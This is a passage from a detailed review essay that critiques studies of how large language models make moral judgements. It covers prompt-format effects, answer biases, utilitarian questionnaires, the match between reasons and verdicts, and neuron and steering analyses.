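A model can appear to have a moral preference because of the form in which it has to answer. Oh and Demberg re-examined research on a self-driving car with failed brakes in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025). In each scenario, the model had to choose the better of two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. Kazuhiro Takemoto had used such choices to measure how far several models favoured the young, the law-abiding or the larger group.

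Oh and Demberg first reproduced his results for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, using its smallest version. They then made changes that should not matter, such as renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" or swapping the two labels. The model's decisions changed, often reversing the original result.

Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios had not distributed the characters evenly between the two labels. If "Case 1" spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios, for example, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to prefer the young. When they balanced the scenarios, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared, leaving choices that looked random.

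They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. That conclusion is too broad if it covers claims about every model and every question. In scenarios without a real dilemma, the models they tested chose well whatever the form of the prompt. Labels seem to matter most when a model has no firm preference, much as wording seems to sway people who are undecided about pulling the lever.

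The words "yes" and "no" can have a similar effect. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, usually endorsing the option of doing nothing.

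A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, but not people, tended to answer "no", so reversing the question could reverse the models' advice. According to the study's preprint, GPT-4o was the exception. In a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas, the models showed both biases again. People showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

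An omission bias favours leaving the lever alone however the question is worded, whereas a bias towards "no" favours leaving it alone if the question is "Should I pull the lever?" and pulling it if the question is "Should I leave the lever alone?" A model that answers "no" to each question 70% of the time favours pulling the lever in 30% of its answers to the first and 70% of its answers to the second. The average is 50%, so the model has no preference between the options.

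This bias is a particular problem for comparisons between law and morality, because "no" has opposite meanings in the natural questions. Answering no to "Is it permissible to pull the lever?" condemns the bystander, while answering no to "Is the bystander guilty?" acquits them. The model in the example would approve of the act 30% of the time and acquit the bystander 70% of the time. A researcher who overlooked the bias would wrongly report that the legal frame had made the model 40 percentage points more lenient.

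It is unclear how widespread the omission bias is. Engel and colleagues found their GPT models more willing to intervene than people, while Cheung and colleagues found their models less willing. The two teams used different dilemmas, wordings and human samples, any of which could explain the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini also tended to answer "yes" to questions about the lever, so not every model leans towards "no".

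### Who tells the story, and how the model must answer

Most requests for moral advice are about ordinary quarrels. For a study published in March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model had rewritten each story in 11 ways:

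- Three versions made small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence.
- Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, and the other told the story in the third person.
- Six added or substituted a short persuasive remark, such as that everyone the narrator had asked was on their side.

The researchers also changed the answering procedure. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate part of the prompt for developers' standing instructions), or removed the instructions and let the model advise in any form. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict.

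| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

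Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the small edits as harmless because their effect was no larger than the models' ordinary inconsistency, which averaged 8.3%. But 8.3% is the share of stories on which three identical runs did not all agree. Any two of those runs would disagree less often, on about 5.5% of stories if the third run always matched one of them. The small edits therefore probably did change a few verdicts, especially for GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of stories.

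The change in point of view had a much clearer effect. It tended to produce more verdicts that both parties or neither was at fault. Some of this may be reasonable, since a first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, and a reader may allow for that. The researchers say they tailored the instructions to each format, so part of the 24.3% may come from the instructions rather than the narrator.

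Persuasive remarks didn't always help the narrator. In one story, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea and ended by asking whether he was at fault. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three of the four blamed him.

The answering procedure seems to matter most, but the table exaggerates its effect. For the test of procedures, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of stories with each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of unstable cases. The figure for free advice is also less exact, because another model had to sort the replies into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 replies agreed on the verdict only 66% of the time,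 though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

When models gave free advice instead of choosing a verdict, the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. Models that had previously judged the narrator mostly offered support and practical suggestions. This suggests that asking for a verdict on a legal dilemma may itself make a model more severe, even if nobody mentions a statute.

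The reasoning models o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B were also inconsistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the same sample of stories.

### Changes of wording that should matter

A model that never changed its answer would pass all these tests and still be useless. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested for this fault, giving the same answer when the meaning has changed, in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025). They altered a word or two in each of 30 short descriptions of behaviour so that the meaning changed substantially. One group of people rated the originals and another rated the altered versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), with 374 people across the two groups. The researchers also gave both sets to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained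 on the results of psychological experiments.

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original dilemmas, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered versions. The table shows why the correlations fell.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
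| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 descriptions, the change in meaning moved people's average rating by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Schröder and colleagues infer that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning.

Their title claims more than results from four older models can support, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did much worse than the other two. Some of the altered sentences are also odd, such as one about closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. A model might treat the odd word as a mistake and rate the more usual sentence instead, although the instructions warned that strange wording was intentional. But the example about prisoners isn't odd, and reading "rightfully" as "wrongfully" would be a serious error in a legal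 case.

This makes it hard to interpret a finding that a legal frame had no effect. The model may have taken the law into account and reached the same verdict, or it may have matched the prompt to a familiar trolley case and given the new words little weight.

### Different scenarios and different questions

The choice of scenario can matter more than the wording. *A moral Turing test* found that two old GPT-3.5 models, like people, were more reluctant to do harm in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi and colleagues (January 2026) looked for such differences in a wider range of cases. They used 12 scenarios to compare ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,675 Persian–English bilinguals from earlier studies in Iran.

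Both models answered that they would not push the man off the footbridge, as did 64% of the people. Given the options of pushing him, diverting the trolley with a switch or doing nothing, both chose the switch. They also accepted taking the respondent's own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did 55.5% of people. But they condemned taking organs from a comatose patient, which they rated 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children. In everyday cases, they answered that they would not keep money from a lost wallet or lie on a CV.

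Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to context and are not uniformly utilitarian. The pattern of answers supports this, but the evidence is thin. They used the ordinary chat interface and report only one choice or rating from each model for each question. When a model declined to answer, they sent a follow-up message requiring it to choose, which turned abstentions into moral answers, the mistake Himmelreich warned about. The everyday cases also reveal little about moral theory, since most utilitarians would disapprove of lying on a CV.

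A researcher can also keep the scenario the same and ask about something other than what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) did this with stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offence ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Six models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1) answered three questions about each story: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

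On average, the models answered that reporting was right, and that they would do it themselves, in more than 90% of cases. They predicted that people would report in only about half. These predictions also depended much more on who the culprit was than the models' other answers did. When a witness's best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

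A model's own decisions followed its view of what is right, not its prediction of what people do. The researchers call the divergence between that view and that prediction an inconsistency, which is misleading, because anyone can believe both that witnesses should report burglaries and that many of them protect their friends. The predictions correlated well with the judgements of four annotators on 80 of the cases, but the annotators belonged to the research team, so this is weak evidence about real witnesses.

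The researchers state that every model gave valid answers more than 95% of the time, and they attribute the invalid ones mainly to technical failures. But their figures show that DeepSeek's rate of valid answers was 81.7% for the question "Do you report it?" and over 99% for the other two questions. Random technical failures would not be concentrated in one question. DeepSeek may have been refusing to answer as a witness, in which case its reporting rate excludes those refusals.

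### The baseline for a legal effect

A difference between a model's answers to a legal prompt and a moral one shows the effect of the law only if it is larger than the differences between its answers to equivalent wordings. Running each prompt more times makes the estimate for that wording more precise, but doesn't show how the model would answer an equivalent one.

Four of Himmelreich's prompts for the switch case ask "Should I pull the lever?" They differ in whether they name or describe the case and in the order of the two answers. GPT-4o answered yes in 14%, 14%, 100% and 100% of runs, and o3 in 86%, 94%, 94% and 98%. Suppose a researcher wrote four legal prompts whose results varied just as much. For the difference between the two averages to be significant by the usual statistical test, it would have to be about 86 percentage points for GPT-4o, but only about 9 for o3. Researchers therefore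 have to measure a separate baseline for each model and dilemma.

Comparing prompts in pairs is more efficient. The researcher tests several wordings, each with and without the same legal sentence, and compares the two results for each wording. If the sentence lowers the intervention rate by about 30 points every time, it is probably responsible for the fall. If the rate falls by 80 points in two wordings and rises by 20 in the other two, the average is still a fall of 30 points, but no single wording produced a change close to that. Ding and colleagues' "lawful" frame lowered the rate by 29 points, but they don't report the effect of a second wording of the same instruction.

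The rewordings have to keep the meaning. Swapping labels, reversing the answers and describing a case from the model's training data all do this, but replacing "should" with "permissible" changes the meaning, as does asking for a verdict instead of advice. If the legal question requires such a change, the moral question needs it too. For example, a researcher could compare "Is the bystander guilty under this statute?" with "Is the bystander morally to blame?", since "no" clears the bystander in both. The researcher should alternate the legal and moral prompts on the same day to allow for changes like GPT-4o's in March 2026.

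The experiment also needs a change that should alter the verdict, and Schröder and colleagues' prisoners illustrate why. One could give the model two statutes that differ by a few words, one allowing a defence of necessity for intentional killing and one excluding it. A model that gives the same verdict under both isn't applying the statute, even if its answers are consistent.

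## Does one utilitarian–deontological scale describe language models?

If a single utilitarian–deontological scale described language models, a model that pulls the lever in 80% of dilemmas should agree more strongly with other utilitarian ideas than one that pulls it in 50%. It should also justify its choices more often by their results. The two models' internal activity might differ in a matching way. Researchers have looked for such patterns in models' questionnaire answers, written reasons and neurons.

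### Generous models that reject harm

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which scores impartial beneficence separately from instrumental harm. The researchers put each of the nine statements in six formats, some with the order of the options reversed, to offset bias towards particular answer labels or positions. They ran every version ten times and averaged the replies. Their human baseline came from 282 people, and a survey of 15,420 people in Latin America had produced very similar averages.

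The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 1 is strong disagreement, 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| ChatGPT | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
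| Yi-6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most of the models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. But only five of the 15 models differed from people in both ways. Ten of the 14 models with consistent answers about beneficence scored significantly higher than people, and nine of the 11 with consistent answers about harm scored significantly lower. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than people on both measures, and larger models tended to be less enthusiastic about beneficence. Even the counts of significant differences are generous, because the statistical test treated hundreds of replies to the same four or five statements as independent.

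A single scale still describes the results poorly. Averaged over all nine statements, ChatGPT and Gemini 1.0 Pro both score about 4.0, although Gemini is much more impartial and much more opposed to harm. Across the 11 models with two usable scores, the correlation between them is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance in so small a group. A model's answers to trolley cases, which mostly measure instrumental harm, are therefore a poor guide to how much it thinks people owe to strangers.

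The researchers call the models' combination of views an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the public's views nor those of philosophers of any particular school. The term makes the combination sound stranger than it is, since someone who gives away half their income and would never torture anyone also holds it. A rule against harming people rules out some ways of helping others without necessarily limiting how much one helps. The low harm scores may also come partly from safety training, since the statements mention torture and the deaths of innocent people.

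Nine statements are few, so the team had GPT-4 write 90 more and asked three experts on utilitarianism to check them. Nine of the models gave similar average answers to both sets, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few familiar sentences. However, nobody gave the new statements to people for comparison.

### Why groups of models accept more harm

A model's score can also change when it discusses a case with copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models, alone and in groups of two or three. The groups had six rounds of discussion to work towards a shared judgement. Each copy then reflected privately and rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7.

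In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. All six models became more accepting, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case. Groups wrote and read far more text than a model working alone, so the effect may not require a group. A single model that reconsidered its answer six times would be a useful control.

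Groups of people show a similar shift. In an earlier study using the CNI model, the shift came from greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in attachment to norms or reluctance to act. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the shift in language models has other causes, which vary from model to model, but their evidence is confusing.

They report that, with the six models pooled, groups scored higher on impartial beneficence. But the table of results for each model, labelled as group compared with solo, has significant negative figures for GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ and no significant positive ones. For instrumental harm, five of the six models have significant positive figures. The text may be wrong, or the table's signs may be reversed. In either case, unless the two halves of the table use opposite sign conventions, the two scores moved in opposite directions in three models,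 which could not happen on a single scale.

The results on the CNI dilemmas are no clearer. In the pooled data, groups became significantly more favourable only to acts that both the norm and the consequences supported. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences (C), as in people. Under the CNI equations, however, a rise in C increases approval at least as much when the consequences support an act but the norm forbids it, and the pooled data showed no significant rise for those acts. The paper also defines this category as acts that maximise welfare but later describes it as containing the worst outcomes. The explanations for the shift in personal dilemmas don't look solid, though the shift itself does.

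### Reasons before and after the answer

Models' written reasons might reveal information that a score leaves out. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave many models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model had to choose which of two groups to save. The groups contained one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status.

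After reading about 100 replies, the researchers drew up MoralLens, a list of 16 reasons that models commonly gave. They classed eight as consequentialist, including saving the most lives, saving the most years of life, and saving people who have dependants or will contribute more to society. The eight deontological reasons included treating everyone as equal, choosing at random, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the reasons in each reply. Its labels matched a human check fairly well, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

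Models gave consequentialist reasons about 62% of the time when they explained themselves after answering, and about 53% of the time when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before the answer as tending to favour deontology, but on average it was almost evenly split, and it leaned clearly towards deontology only in the dilemmas about gender. The results support the change between the two conditions better than they support the claim about which theory dominates.

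Models that reasoned first saved the larger group about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those that answered first. On the usual scoring, reasoning first made the models' choices more utilitarian but their reasons less so. The table compares this with two other changes in the same study. "Preference training" means further training on which of two replies people prefer.

| Change | Consequentialist reasons | Saving the larger group |
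|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer instead of after it | Fewer | More often |
| A reasoning model instead of a similar ordinary one | More in five of six pairs | More often in all six pairs |
| Preference training | Fewer in three of four models | More often in all four |

Reasons and choices shifted in the same direction in most of the reasoning models but diverged in the other two comparisons, so a researcher could not have predicted the change in choices from the change in reasons alone.

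Part of the mismatch comes from how the list classifies reasons. Models that appealed more often to equality, a "deontological" reason, also saved the larger group more often. This is unsurprising, because utilitarians also count every life equally, which is why they think five lives count for more than one. The list also classifies saving the strong as consequentialist, whatever good it is supposed to do. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that several reasons could belong to either theory.

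A model's average position also depends on how many cases the researcher includes in which the two groups are the same size. Every model gave more deontological reasons in these cases than when the sizes differed, since there was no larger number to save. More capable models changed their reasons more between the two kinds of case. None of the cases involves using anyone as a means, so a deontologist could save the larger group without breaking a rule.

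Samway and colleagues suggest that models that answer first rely on associations learned in training and then build a consequentialist justification. They may be right, but the two conditions also led to different choices, which need different justifications. For example, a model that has already chosen to save one child over five elderly people can't justify that choice by the number of lives saved, but it may cite the years the child has left. Comparing explanations only where both conditions led to the same choice would remove this problem.

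### Reasoning or rhetoric

A well-argued explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for signs of this in 13 models. They collected more than 600 replies to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a lifeboat case, and had other models score the replies on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles.

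The two highest stages of Kohlberg's scale accounted for 86% of the models' replies, compared with roughly 20% among human adults. About half of adults are at stage 4, but only 10% of the replies were. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. A high score on Kohlberg's scale does not show whether a reply is utilitarian or deontological, because principled arguments about welfare and about rights can both score highly.

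Some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave explanations at stage 5 or 6 for choices that Kasat and colleagues placed at stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

There is good evidence that the models use uniform language, but weaker evidence that this language is empty. Kohlberg designed the stages to classify reasons, and people at the same stage can choose opposite actions, so it is unclear how an action alone can belong to stage 3. Across all the models, reasons and actions were strongly associated. Kasat and colleagues also treat the similar scores on all six dilemmas as a failure to respond to the details of each case, but two replies can be at the same stage and differ in content. They concede that the highest stages resemble what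 developers train models to write, and they didn't check the scores against human ratings.

Ding and colleagues' hand check is a more direct test of coherence. They found that 14% of answers under a deontology prompt conflicted with their explanations. Even a perfect match between answers and explanations would not establish coherence, because a model could write an explanation to fit an answer it had reached in some other way.

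### The case against relying on verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that hardly any research had addressed this question. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with some reference answer. Although 33 also asked for reasons, none tested whether the verdicts were based on those reasons.

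Their objection to scoring verdicts is philosophical. On most complex moral questions, reasonable people disagree, so there is no agreed answer for a model to match. Averaging the public's answers doesn't help, because different methods of combining them give different results and the combined views may contradict each other. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask of a model what we ask of one another, that it be reasonable. A reasonable agent, on their account,

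- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- can justify them with adequate reasons;
- treats morally similar cases alike; and
- makes reasonable mistakes when it makes mistakes.

Pushing the man off the footbridge and refusing to may both be reasonable. How often a model pushes him can place it on the utilitarian–deontological scale, but doesn't show whether it has any consistent grounds for pushing. Suppose a model explains that it pulled the lever because five lives outweigh one. If it still pulls the lever with one person on each track, that probably wasn't its reason, but if it stops, the explanation has passed at least one test.

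The proposal still includes verdicts. Somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable, and that again requires a reference standard, though a looser one. Checking consistency also largely means comparing verdicts across cases. A person who follows a model's advice is affected by the verdict, however good the reasons were. The argument is strongest against studies that examine only verdicts.

Snoswell and colleagues also complain that nearly every test gives the model a preselected set of morally relevant facts. Trolley cases are an extreme example, since they contain little except the number of people and how they will die. A model might handle them well and still fail to detect a moral problem in a long email thread.

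### Ethics-related neurons in a Llama model

If explanations are unreliable, researchers can try to look at the computation itself. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of neurons, the individual units of the network, while a small 2024 model from Meta answered 54 moral prompts. They used a tool from the research organisation Transluce that ranks neurons by how extreme their activity is compared with their own usual range, and provides a computer-generated description of what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm", "fairness" or "duty", and removed some misleading matches by hand.

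Of the 31 trolley prompts, 15 varied how the trolley could be diverted, for example by a lever, a software command or a bribe, and 16 varied who was on the tracks. The other 23 prompts were classic dilemmas, political questions, questions about ethics and role-playing scenarios.

About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in each set of prompts. The first one typically came third in the list for the trolley prompts and ninth for the others. Moral vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference. A prompt asking the model to rank five moral values was full of such words, yet its first ethics-related neuron came 78th. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harming people matters more, though they note exceptions, such as a question about America's role in the world that had an ethics-related neuron in second place.

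The ranking also depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. It was among the ten highest-ranked neurons in every trolley prompt. When the researchers stopped counting it as ethics-related, the first ethics-related neuron in the trolley prompts typically ranked sixth or seventh instead of third. In the other prompts, the first one still typically ranked ninth, so a smaller difference remained.

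The model's answers were less consistently utilitarian than its reputation suggests. It recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley prompts and gave no definite recommendation in 11, including the ordinary lever case. It recommended against intervening only once, when pulling the lever would have killed a homeless person to save five wealthy people.

### Why the audit cannot show what causes an answer

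A neuron may be active without influencing the model's answer. To test whether it has an influence, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the answer changes. Dasdan and colleagues did not do this, and they are careful not to claim that the ethics-related neurons produced the answers.

Their recordings have other limits that would make a causal reading risky:

- The tool covers the prompt and the reply together. A neuron that responds to the word "utilitarian" may be reacting to the model's own explanation.
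- The neuron data and the verdicts come from separate runs of each prompt, so the researchers can't link a pattern of activity to a particular answer.
- They kept one run of each kind per prompt. Two prompts with the same words but different spacing had their first ethics-related neuron in fourth and second place.
- There were no prompts without moral content. Ethics-related neurons might also make up 5% of the list for a recipe.

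The low share doesn't show that ethics plays a small part, either. A model deciding who should get a kidney needs to represent medicine and numbers, and the neurons that do so may carry morally important information even if their descriptions contain no ethical words. Even a causal result for this model might not hold for the much larger models people now use.

The audit's neuron rankings couldn't place the model on a scale between utilitarianism and deontology, even if the neurons did determine its answers. The audit sorted neurons into ethics-related and other, and a word such as "harm" fits either theory.

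### Changing the activity

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) ran the kind of test missing from the audit, using the same Llama model and two others of similar size. Shi asked the models about everyday actions in two ways. One version cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Shi then looked for "directions" (patterns of activity across many units) that separated the two kinds of question, and for others that separated acceptable from unacceptable actions.

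Each model had a direction for the type of question and another for acceptability, with almost no correlation between them. The training examples contained equal numbers of every combination of the two, so any two directions that tracked these features accurately would have been nearly uncorrelated. Still, the result means that the difference between rules and consequences isn't just the difference between strict and lenient verdicts.

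Adding the question-type direction to a model's activity changed its judgements. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average shift was more than twice as large as the shifts from two random directions of the same size. This is evidence that the question-type direction has a causal effect, though the random directions also changed the answers.

It is much less certain that the direction represents a way of reasoning. On 32 new questions with different wording, a classifier based on Qwen's activity identified the type correctly 19 times (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and a simple keyword search got 75% right. Shi rightly avoids the words "deontological" and "utilitarian", because a model can distinguish two ways of being asked a question without adopting a moral theory. A prompt that mentions a law could likewise alter a model's activity without making it use legal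 reasoning.

Other researchers have found more than two moral patterns. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) used the activity of six models to train classifiers that predict the correct answers to questions about deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense. The classifier trained on deontology worked fairly well on virtue, while the one trained on common sense did little better than chance on justice. If the models had used a single sense of good and bad, a classifier trained on one topic should have worked about equally well on the others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found separate directions for several kinds of moral concern, and changing them altered the models' moral answers.

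Xu and colleagues found that their classifiers relied partly on superficial features of the questions, so some of the failures may reflect differences in format. When the deontological and utilitarian classifiers confidently disagreed about a case, the model's answers also varied more between runs. This could reflect a conflict between two considerations, or just a hard question.

An experiment can easily produce a single scale if it allows no other result. *Where Paths Split* (2026) tried to steer models between the two theories. It had them begin their reasoning with "From a [...] perspective" and measured how likely they were to fill the gap with "deontological" or "utilitarian". One reason the paper gives for this choice is that even human readers find it hard to judge how utilitarian a free answer is. The method measures precisely how well the steering works, but it cannot show whether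 a model would otherwise have weighed both considerations or asked for more information.
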